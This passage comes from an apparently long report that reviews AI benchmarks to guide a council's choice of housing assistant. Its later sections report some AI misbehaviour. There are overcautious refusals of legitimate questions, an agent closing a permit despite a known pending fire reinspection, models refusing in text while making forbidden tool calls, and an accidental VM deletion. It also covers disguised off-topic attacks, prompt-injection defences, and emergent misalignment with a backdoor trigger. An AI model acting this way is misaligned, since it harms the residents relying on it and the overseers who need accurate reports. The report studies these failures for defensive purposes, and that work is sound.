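| Source of the real queries | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real queries | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Their task | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
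| Access to OpenEvidence | Web browser | Programming interface |
| Highest rated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

### Who had an interest in the result

Both studies have drawn suspicion. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded that the journal retract the NYU paper and accused its authors of hiding a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to power an in-house medical assistant, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required.

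The accusation, if true, gives the NYU team a motive but doesn't identify an error in the scores. The company's criticism of the public benchmarks is stronger, since the questions and answers may have been in the general models' training data. But that can't explain the scores physicians gave on the 100 hospital queries, because those queries had never been public. UpToDate also complained that nobody else could reproduce the results. That complaint is reasonable, because the team released its scoring guide and some sample questions but kept the full set private.

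OpenEvidence had an even more direct interest in the other study. It emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit the raters, and only about 1% of them completed the evaluation. Those who did may differ from those who ignored the email. But none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, they fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so other doctors can rate the same answers, which makes this study easier to check than the first.

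The dispute also shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the supplier. OpenEvidence gave access to its programming interface for the favourable study, while the NYU team had to type its questions into a browser. Before signing a contract, a council considering a specialised housing product should ask for the right to test it and publish the results.

### Why exams and real queries can have different winners

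In each study, the real queries came from the kind of system that performed better. This could easily happen without cheating. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. If many doctors do the same, each system receives the questions it already handles well, so a sample of real questions from one system will favour that system.

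Sampling cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. On these, Vishwanath found OpenEvidence about 25 points behind GPT, whereas Feng and colleagues found it ahead, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. Other possible causes include the particular questions sampled, the marking, how the teams accessed the tools and which versions they tested. Vishwanath's team used a panel of models to mark each answer against a fixed list of points, while Feng's team had physicians compare two answers directly. A fixed list rewards an answer for each expected point it includes, but a physician may prefer an answer that leaves some out.

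AI judges are unreliable, but they don't always pick general models as the winner, so their use may not explain the difference. Feng and colleagues tested whether general models favour their own kind by asking GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to judge the same pairs as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy, but the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, and disagreed mostly about the order of the others.

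Zhao and colleagues clarify the difference between exams and practice with a benchmark of 1,536 medical items in Chinese. They tested ten systems, including two made for medicine, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4. One part of the benchmark is a multiple-choice test of clinical guidelines. Another describes a patient and states the question to answer. The hardest part gives the system a complete laboratory report without saying what the problem is. For example, given a report on a patient with fatty liver disease, the system has to work out for itself that it should assess the risk of liver scarring.

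On the guideline test, every system answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 questions correctly. These scores are too close to rank the systems, so the test would be a poor basis for choosing a product. Scores varied more when the systems had to apply the guidelines, ranging from 29% to 66% of the available points on the described patients and from 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. OpenEvidence came seventh on the described patients and first on the laboratory reports.

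The systems reasoned better than their low scores suggest. Some points were given only if an answer named a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, so a correct interpretation could lose points for omitting a reference that the instructions did not ask for. Longer answers also scored higher, by about six percentage points per 1,000 characters, but OpenEvidence still ranked first on the laboratory reports after the researchers adjusted for length.

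Baichuan-M4 is the best example here of a model that specialisation may have helped. It earned 66% of the points on the described patients, compared with 45% for the best general model. In obstetrics and gynaecology it earned 53%, while none of the other nine systems scored above 27%. But it was the worst of the ten at finding relevant information in laboratory reports and at recommending next steps. An organisation that bought it for its overall score could be surprised by either weakness.

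Zhao and colleagues did not test the general models with a document search attached, so their results can't show how much of the specialised systems' lead would remain if every system could search the same documents. They also used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other systems through programming interfaces. For these reasons they decline to draw any conclusion about medical systems as a class. On NOHARM, an earlier safety benchmark, a specialised model also beat the best general one, but only by a very narrow margin, according to a reviewer of Vishwanath's paper.

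None of these tests followed what happened to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there is too little evidence to claim that any of the systems improves patients' health. She also thinks overall ratings by doctors favour general models, which write more fluently. A housing test would have the same gap if officers rated the answers highly but nobody checked whether residents got onto the waiting list.

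### Law, finance and science

Legal research has moved in a similar direction, although specialised tools began with a clearer advantage. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools retrieved documents before answering, yet they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted both false statements of law and citations that did not support the claim as hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, but it had to answer without retrieving documents, so the comparison does not separate the effect of legal specialisation from that of having documents. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the better-scoring tools, gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions, which left it fewer chances to be wrong.

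General chatbots have since gained web search. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three legal research products and found it about as accurate as they were. The legal products were still better at citing suitable authorities, which matters to lawyers who must cite them in court.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared the work that 127 law students produced on six legal tasks when randomly assigned Vincent AI (a legal assistant with document retrieval), o1-preview (a general reasoning model from OpenAI) or no AI. Both systems made the students faster and generally improved their work. Students analysed the problems more deeply with o1-preview, but some hallucinations got into their finished documents. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. A firm could reasonably choose either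 system, depending on whether it worries more about shallow analysis or false citations.

The best-known specialised model in finance is BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg announced in 2023. It has 50 billion weights and was trained from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* Despite Bloomberg's enormous private archive, GPT-4, a newer general model, did better at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions that required calculations from company reports.

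Specialised models lost in science too. On the SEE benchmark, from 2026, they averaged 25.0% and general models averaged 37.3%.

### The age of the model inside

GPT-4 was newer than BloombergGPT and had taken far more computation to train, so comparing them shows the combined effect of specialisation, age and size. That isn't enough to conclude that specialisation fails. The same difficulty affects many specialised products, because their developers spend months adapting an existing model and then sell the result while newer general models appear.

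A little algebra separates the two effects. Let *S* be the specialised model's score, *B*₀ the score of the older model its developers started from, and *B*₁ the score of the current general model. Then

*S* − *B*₁ = (*S* − *B*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀).

The first bracket is the gain from specialisation and the second is the general progress made since. Suppose the older model answered 60% of housing questions correctly, its specialised version answers 68%, and the current general model answers 75%. The specialised model scores seven points lower than the current general model, even though specialisation added eight. The supplier might get very good results by repeating the same work on the current model, but the gain could be smaller because that model may already have much of the knowledge the specialist training would add.

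Published comparisons usually report only *S* and *B*₁. Researchers often cannot measure *B*₀ because suppliers keep the underlying model secret. Vishwanath concedes that his team can't tell why the clinical products did worse without knowing how those products work. One reviewer of his paper remarked that benchmark studies partly measure how new a model is, which favours general models because their makers release new versions more often. The team agreed that specialisation might matter more if general models improved more slowly.

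The two studies may also have tested different systems under the name OpenEvidence. The NYU team used OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, and its final versions of the general models in February 2026. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence in June 2026. OpenEvidence has no public version numbers, so they could record only the date, and its maker may have replaced the underlying model between the two studies.

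The council can avoid much of this uncertainty when it chooses a product. It can ask the supplier which model the product uses and when the supplier last changed the model. It can also give a current general model the same housing documents and a page of instructions, then test both on the council's own questions. If the specialised product doesn't do better, its specialisation is probably not worth paying for.

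### Small models on questions about government

The evidence closest to the housing assistant comes from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). The team, led from the Open Data Institute in London and a NASA data science office, used a language model to write 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the UK government's website, imitating the way people ask for advice on internet forums. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs. The questions cover benefits, tax, housing and the other main subjects on the site, and each has an imagined asker with an age, income and region.

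The researchers tested 11 models on part of the set. They gave seven models all 7,355 questions in one public portion and gave the four ChatGPT models a sample of 500 questions. The models could not search, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training. The researchers leave tests with search to future work. The benchmark is therefore a fair guide to how a model performs without documents, but the council's assistant and most public chatbots would look things up.

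To mark an answer, software divides both the model's answer and the reference answer into single factual claims. A small language model then decides which of the model's claims the reference supports. If the reference contains *K* facts and the model makes *M* claims, of which *s* have support, then

precision *P* = *s*/*M*, recall *R* = min(*s*/*K*, 1), and score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose the reference answer to a question about the waiting list contains four facts, and a model makes eight claims, six of which are supported. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is capped at 1, and its score is about 0.86. The formula is flawed because it counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. A model that only restated one of the four facts four times would score 1. Majithia and colleagues say that the people who checked the process rarely found overlapping claims, but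 also describe the longest answers as repetitive.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.233 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.245 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
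| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

The table gives results for seven of the models when they had only basic instructions. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond those in the reference answer.

Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights and can run on a good office computer, has a higher mean score than ChatGPT 5.2. This is weaker evidence for small models than it appears, because the gap is roughly the size of the margin of error on ChatGPT's mean, which is about 0.03 either way with only 500 questions and such variable scores. Llama 3.1 8B also marked the answers, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own.

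ChatGPT 5.2, the larger model, had better median scores than Llama, but a minority of very bad answers pulled its average down. The researchers limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, the fragments in which a model produces text, and this may have cut short a model that writes at length or works through a problem before replying. If so, a developer could avoid some of the worst scores by raising the limit.

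For a council, the bad answers matter more than the typical one, and every model tested produced some. A resident would have trouble recognising them because the models hardly ever declined to answer. The highest abstention rate was 1.37%, and the abstention detector wrongly flags about one answer in 150, so most of the table's rates are too low to distinguish from its errors. The models' answers also contained far more than the government's own guidance. Majithia and colleagues want the models to give shorter answers and state more often that they might be wrong.

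Asking for brevity may not be enough. When the researchers added three sample questions and answers to the instructions, most of the models wrote less, but most of those also scored lower. The effect varied among small models. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.842 to 0.797, while Qwen3 32B improved to 0.860, almost matching Claude 4.5 Haiku, the highest scorer.

"Open" and "small" need separate treatment because some open models, whose weights anyone can download, are huge. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, more than 100 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B and far too many for a council's own modest hardware. It still had the lowest mean score of the 11 models in the benchmark, perhaps because, as Majithia and colleagues suggest, it specialises in writing code. Its successor, Kimi K3, did much better on the Chinese medical benchmark, where Zhao and colleagues ranked it highest of their eight general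 models, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a test in Chinese on mainly Chinese guidelines may favour a Chinese model.

Majithia and colleagues conclude that open models can compete with closed ones on these questions, and advise governments against long contracts for a single model. That advice is sound even if the exact ranking is unreliable, because the ranking is likely to change during a contract. Their results don't show that a small model can handle the council's hardest cases, because the reference answers are short, at about 500 characters, and most of the questions ask for the steps in a government procedure. A question that combines residence, employment and shared custody requires a model to apply rules as well as recall them, and the medical results suggest that systems with nearly identical recall scores can differ widely when they have to apply them.

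Whether the saving justifies the risk depends on the number of questions. Suppose a frontier model costs two pence per answer and a small one costs a thirtieth of that, the largest saving in the Nvidia researchers' estimate. At 40,000 questions a year, the council would pay £800 for the frontier model and about £27 for the small one. The difference would cover only a few days of a technician's time, less than the council would need to maintain the model if it hosted it itself. A national service with 40 million questions a year would save over £770,000 at the same prices, enough to pay for staff to maintain the small model and test it thoroughly.

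## Experiments that change the limits and keep the model

Researchers can measure how a limit affects a model's score by giving the model the same tasks with and without it. Comparisons of finished products can't isolate this effect, because the products usually contain different models. The results depend heavily on the kind of limit. For example, an instruction to stay on one subject often fails, while a shorter list of tools can improve a model's performance.

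### Telling a model to keep to one subject

The easiest way to narrow the housing assistant is to write "answer only questions about housing" in its standing instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow this kind of instruction. It defines operational safety as a model's ability to accept or refuse requests appropriately when it has a specific purpose, so an assistant that refuses everything fails as badly as one that refuses nothing.

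The team wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions listed what each assistant could and could not do, supplied a standard reply for anything else, and warned the model about attempts to manipulate it. Each assistant then received 50 English questions on its own subject and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated ones. It also received the same exam questions after another model had reworded them to resemble requests within its subject. For example, a question about the French Revolution might become a tenant's request to a housing assistant for help with a history display in the entrance hall.

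A model's score is 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the share of on-topic questions it accepts and *R* is the average of its two refusal rates. The score is low whenever either number is low. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions and refused 98.38% of the plain exam questions but only 63.35% of the disguised ones, so its *R* is about 80.9% and its score is 89.0.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
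|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
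| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

A written instruction was nearly enough to keep the strongest models on their subject, although Lei and colleagues report that flagship models still answered a coding question when it was further disguised. The cheaper models failed in different ways. GPT-4o mini kept to its subject by turning away a third of the people it was supposed to help, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost any plain exam question.

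Size explains only part of the variation. In the Qwen-3 family, the version with 1.7 billion weights scored 17.4 and the one with eight billion scored 79.3, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion both scored about 72. Letting the model reason step by step before answering cut the 32-billion version's score from 71.6 to 34.2 but raised the 30-billion version's from 65.1 to 88.6. The council would therefore have to test the exact model and settings it meant to use.

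It is less clear how much the failures matter. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this is a warning of worse failures. The benchmark doesn't test that link, and an answer about the French Revolution would do a council little harm. A question about appealing a benefits decision would be more dangerous, because the resident might act on the answer. It also resembles a housing question much more than an exam question does, so the refusal rates for plain questions probably overstate how reliably the models would refuse it.

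Models that had answered one off-topic question were also more likely to answer others. The researchers let models acting as a human resources assistant answer one disguised off-topic question, then asked more in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused almost every plain question, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. An operator could limit this effect by starting a new conversation after a suspicious request.

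Lei and colleagues tested two remedies that each add a sentence after the user's message. The first tells the model to forget the text above, focus on its standing instructions and then respond. The second tells it to rewrite the question in its shortest form before responding, which tends to remove the disguise. Llama-3.3's score rose from 53.9 to 95.0 with the first remedy and to 77.3 with the second. Qwen-3 (30B) rose from 65.1 to 91.9 with the first and to 83.2 with the second. GPT-5 had less room to improve and reached about 92 with either.

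The same sentences made some models worse. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of the disguised questions but accepted only 56.6% of the legitimate ones, and its score fell from 79.9 to 71.4. Gemma-3 (27B) did worse with both remedies. In Chinese, the reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions from 75% to 30%, even though it had helped the model in English. A council that checked only for off-topic answers might add the reminder and not notice that its assistant had started refusing residents' legitimate questions, especially those written in languages other than English.

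### Instructions about what an assistant may do

The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models, several from 2026, on the related problem of whether an assistant with tools stays within its authority. They ran each of 1,072 simulated work situations twice. In one version they told the model, in its instructions, that it was trusted to operate independently within normal limits. In the other they told it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that it must attend to the risks of its own actions. Another model played a user who pressed the assistant to get on with the job.

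Across both versions, the assistants behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs, according to a model that judged the records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 10%, and Llama-3.3 in more than 80%. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, but unevenly, and it helped least when the difficulty came from misleading information or a long sequence of steps.

An instruction to be careful doesn't help much if the model already classes its own actions as careful. In one published run, an assistant had to prepare a status update for a building permit. A summary stated that the building had passed every inspection, but the underlying records showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still due. The assistant opened the records and saw the discrepancy, but closed the permit anyway when the user insisted on the deadline.

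A polite refusal can also be misleading. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found that they sometimes refused a request in text while making the forbidden tool call. They counted 219 such cases even after strengthening the safety instructions, and almost half came from legal scenarios, where words such as "privilege" readily trigger a refusal. A tester who read only the replies would miss these failures, so tests of an assistant with tools have to check what happened in the systems those tools act on.

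In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks with a stated boundary. The models stayed within it in between 34.4% and 86.7% of runs, and setting it out as a formal document did not consistently help. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the tasks offered no permitted way to reach the goal.

### Moving a rule from the instructions into code

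An organisation can move a rule from the model's instructions into the tools the model uses. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant whose instructions forbid it to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. The cancellation tool doesn't check, so the assistant sometimes cancels such flights. A few lines of code in the tool could compare the flight's date with today's and reject such requests, however the model had interpreted the conversation.

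They call this a symbolic guardrail, a check in ordinary program code that gives the same result every time. Other examples are a confirmation button that the software displays before a cancellation, and a fixed message that replaces the model's account of what it has done. To find out how many rules could work this way, the team reviewed the written policies for three simulated assistants, which handled airline bookings, a car's voice controls and medical records. Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules that applied to the assistants' behaviour. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks.

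The assistants broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in the instructions. The guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and the assistants completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the model gets a clear error and can then try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

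A better model also reduces violations. On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, but the operator could not predict which runs would still break a rule. By adding a check to the cancellation tool, the operator can rule out one specific violation, provided that the check is correct and the flight records are accurate.

The 74% may not apply to a real office. A language model wrote the medical rules because the original benchmark had none, and the other two sets came from researchers, who may prefer rules that are easy to verify. The 33 rules that code could not enforce include some of the most important for a housing assistant, such as not making up information. Others required judgement, as when the model had to recognise whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation before offering it. The developers could block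 the compensation tool until the customer typed the word "compensation", but many customers with a good claim would never type it.

This means the guardrails are useful to the council mainly once the assistant can take actions. Code can ensure that only the applicant withdraws an application, and only after pressing a button, but it can't ensure that the assistant correctly explained what withdrawal would mean.

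### What protection against injected text costs

Checks on single actions do not solve the problem of prompt injection. The design patterns described earlier protect against it but make assistants somewhat less useful. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured this loss of usefulness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced a system called CaMeL.

CaMeL combines two of those patterns. It writes a program before reading any outside material, and it uses a second model without tools to handle untrusted text. It also labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, so the program can't send a confidential address to a stranger even if injected text has changed the recipient.

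The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. The system completed 84% of the tasks without protection and 77% with CaMeL, a drop equal to about one in twelve of the tasks the unprotected system could do. For the tasks completed with CaMeL, the design guaranteed that injected text had not changed the sequence of actions.

The loss is larger for tasks where the right action depends on what the system reads, because the system fixes its plan before reading anything. If a housing officer asks the assistant to "do whatever the landlord's email asks", CaMeL can't safely plan the steps, because it must not take instructions from the email. If she asks it to find the rent in the email and enter it in the tenant's file, it can plan the steps before reading the email. An assistant with a few fixed jobs gets more requests of the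 second type, so it may lose less than the benchmark suggests. However, the benchmark percentages don't include the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

### Why fewer tools can make a model more capable

Limiting an assistant does not always make it less capable. When Son, Ren and colleagues replaced a powerful tool in a programming agent with three weaker ones, the agent solved many more problems.

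Son, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Android Build Repair*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro repair Android apps that would not build, meaning that their source code could not be turned into a working app. Programmers usually build Android apps with Gradle, which they run by typing commands into a shell, a general-purpose text interface to the computer. The researchers gave the model either the shell or three tools that each ran one kind of command. One tool ran the standard build, another ran any Gradle command, and the third changed the version of the Java programming language. Each tool returned the same raw output as the shell, so any gain had to come from how the model called the tools.

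They tested each arrangement on 184 failed builds, with at most 30 calls to the model per problem. In every case the agent could also search, read and edit files.

| Additional tools | Builds repaired at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| General shell | 54.3% |
| General shell, with written guidance on the commands | 58.9% |
| Standard build only | 63.4% |
| All three specific tools | 74.0% |
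| All three specific tools and the general shell | 70.7% |

The shell can do everything the specific tools can, so the agent with the shell had the functions it needed. It also seems to have known what to do, since about a fifth of its calls ran a build and 13% changed the Java version, but it often got the details or the order wrong. With the specific tools, the agent changed the Java version in only 0.6% of its calls and repaired more apps.

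Son and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain over the shell. A named tool with a few fields to fill in resembles the tool calls that models practise in training, while a long shell command gives the model many chances to make a mistake. A short list of tools also removes irrelevant options. To test how much the wording helped, the team replaced names such as "run_build" with meaningless labels and masked the words in the descriptions that revealed what each tool did. The agent still repaired 64.9% of the builds, so the structure of the tools accounts for about half of the gain. The team acknowledges that it can't see inside the model to confirm why.

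The figures support replacing the shell much more strongly than they support removing it completely. Adding the shell back lowered the score by 3.3 percentage points, or about six of the 184 builds, which could easily be chance. The gap between the shell alone and the three tools is about 36 builds. GPT-5-mini similarly improved from 41.5% with the shell to 59.6% with the tools.

In a separate comparison, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with the specific tools did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the shell, at less than a quarter of the price per unit of text. Failed repairs also cost more than successful ones, because the agent kept trying and used almost four times as much input text. The council might therefore gain more from paying a developer to build three good tools than from paying for a more expensive model, at least for tasks with a few standard steps.

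In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a wider range of office work. They gave six models 175 tasks, such as sending messages, managing projects and editing files, in a simulated software company. In one arrangement the agent worked through a web browser, as an employee would. In another it had a small set of tools that people had picked for the task. In a third it could search for tools among more than 18,000. Agents earned up to half the marks for completing parts of a task and the rest only for finishing it.

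The hand-picked tools beat the browser by 13.79 points on average and cut the cost per task by $2.29, or 54%. With a browser, the model has to read whole pages and find the right button, whereas a tool returns only the requested information. When the models had to find the tools themselves, the average gain over the browser fell to 5.39 points.

| Model | Browser | Search among 18,000 tools | Hand-picked tools |
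|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 |

GPT-5 did almost as well when it had to search, and even the hand-picked tools raised its score by only about four points over the browser. GPT-5-mini improved by 16 points with hand-picked tools, but when it had to search, it did slightly worse than with the browser. Limits on tools may therefore matter less as models improve, although they would still help an organisation that wanted to use a cheap model.

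The figures for hand-picked tools are an upper limit for a general assistant. The people who chose the tools knew how to do each task, so their selection gave the model a strong hint. A council designing an assistant for a few known jobs can choose tools in nearly the same way, since it can work out that a repairs enquiry needs the repairs look-up and little else. It can't do this for a request nobody foresaw, for which the general browser may be the only tool that works.

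Besides confusing a model, a large set of tools can let it do damage. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also set the models seven complex jobs in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which accounted for almost 17,000 of the tools. No model completed more than one, and GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake in the Azure tests. If it had not had a deletion tool, it would have failed without doing that damage.

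### How much text the model has to read

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-4.1 could do with hand-picked tools but not when it had to search for them. In half of these tasks, the model found the right tools but did not follow part of the instructions. The researchers suspected that the extra text from the search had distracted it, but they didn't test this.

Du, Tian and colleagues directly tested the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, then lengthened the input with irrelevant material. The input always contained the necessary information, and the models could repeat it when asked. Their performance still fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even at lengths well within what the models' makers advertised.

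Irrelevant sentences might mislead a model, so the team replaced them with blank space, but performance still fell. It also fell when they blocked the models from attending to the added text, and when they put the relevant passage directly before the question. Distraction and difficulty finding the passage can't fully explain these results. Input length itself seems to make it harder for a model to use what it has found.

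This gives the council a reason to retrieve a few passages instead of putting its entire housing policy into the context, even if the policy would fit. The shortest context isn't necessarily the best, though, since the rule for a resident who works in the district may have an exception three pages later. Du and colleagues also found a simple way to recover some of the loss. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence before solving the problem, and the copy then served as a short context. Their models were already old when they published, and newer ones may lose less, so the council should compare short and long contexts on its own questions.

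### When a limit helps people learn

So far, the measure of success has been the model's work. In education, a correct answer from the assistant can prevent learning, so researchers have to measure what people can do once they no longer have the assistant.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, which Bastani and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025, reports an experiment in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics problems in class and then sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

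In practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as them. GPT Tutor's limits had prevented most of the harm, but the higher practice scores had not led to better exam results.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor refused to give answers. The researchers also put each problem's correct solution into its context, along with teachers' advice on common mistakes. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and was right only about half the time. The solutions probably account for much of GPT Tutor's lead during practice, and some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from wrong answers as well as from copying. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove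 wrong answers as a cause of harm but might make copying more tempting.

A later trial of a newer model had a more encouraging result, though it made a different comparison. In 2025, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran a study with 165 students at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, drafted replies to students who were stuck on a mathematics problem, and a human tutor checked each reply before sending it. The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or almost unchanged. Students who received this help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, while students helped by human tutors without AI solved 60.7%.

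With so few students, that advantage could be due to chance. The trial also had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether the teaching limits made the difference. It does show that a limited assistant under close supervision can produce results at least comparable to a human tutor's, which the Turkish study could not test. None of this matters for most housing enquiries, because a resident wants to join the waiting list, not learn about it. It matters more for an assistant that trains new housing officers.

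### When training on one task changes behaviour elsewhere

An organisation can also try to build a limit into the model by fine-tuning it on examples of the permitted task. Unlike an instruction or a tool list, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it may affect behaviour well beyond that task.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, about 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were hostile or harmful. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

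When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, fine-tuning on the same replies didn't produce the wider change, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned about the kind of character who would secretly give a user bad code, and to have behaved like that character in other tasks. Because the model uses the same weights for every task, a change that makes deceptive code more likely can also make other deceptive answers more likely.

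Researchers later found the effect with other training material and in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers then identified patterns of activity inside an affected model that corresponded to a "toxic persona". They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

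A council could accidentally train its assistant on bad advice, because its archive of old emails probably contains some replies that were careless or wrong and many more that became wrong when the rules changed. The experiments used datasets full of harmful answers, so they don't show that a few bad replies in a large archive would have the same effect. They still give the council a reason to have housing officers check the examples before training. Checking would be slow if the council needed the 10,000 or more examples that the Nvidia researchers suggest for each task.

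Ordinary tests could miss the problem. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and its wider misbehaviour also appeared only then. Even without a hidden trigger, a test set containing only housing questions might show improvement while the assistant's answers to everything else had become worse. The council should therefore ask the fine-tuned model the same off-topic and hostile questions as the original. It should also keep a copy of the original, because it cannot remove one lesson from a model's weights as easily as it can delete a bad instruction.

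## Measurements of assistants in public use

In most of these experiments, researchers or language models wrote the questions. Members of the public ask vaguer questions, combine two problems in one, and often leave out the fact the answer depends on. GOV.UK Chat received such questions in two public pilots and has been in general use since spring 2026. Its operator, GDS, has published results from the pilots, so outsiders can judge how much the results show.

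### One question through GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gives the example of a parent who asks, "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?" A full answer needs guidance from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department.

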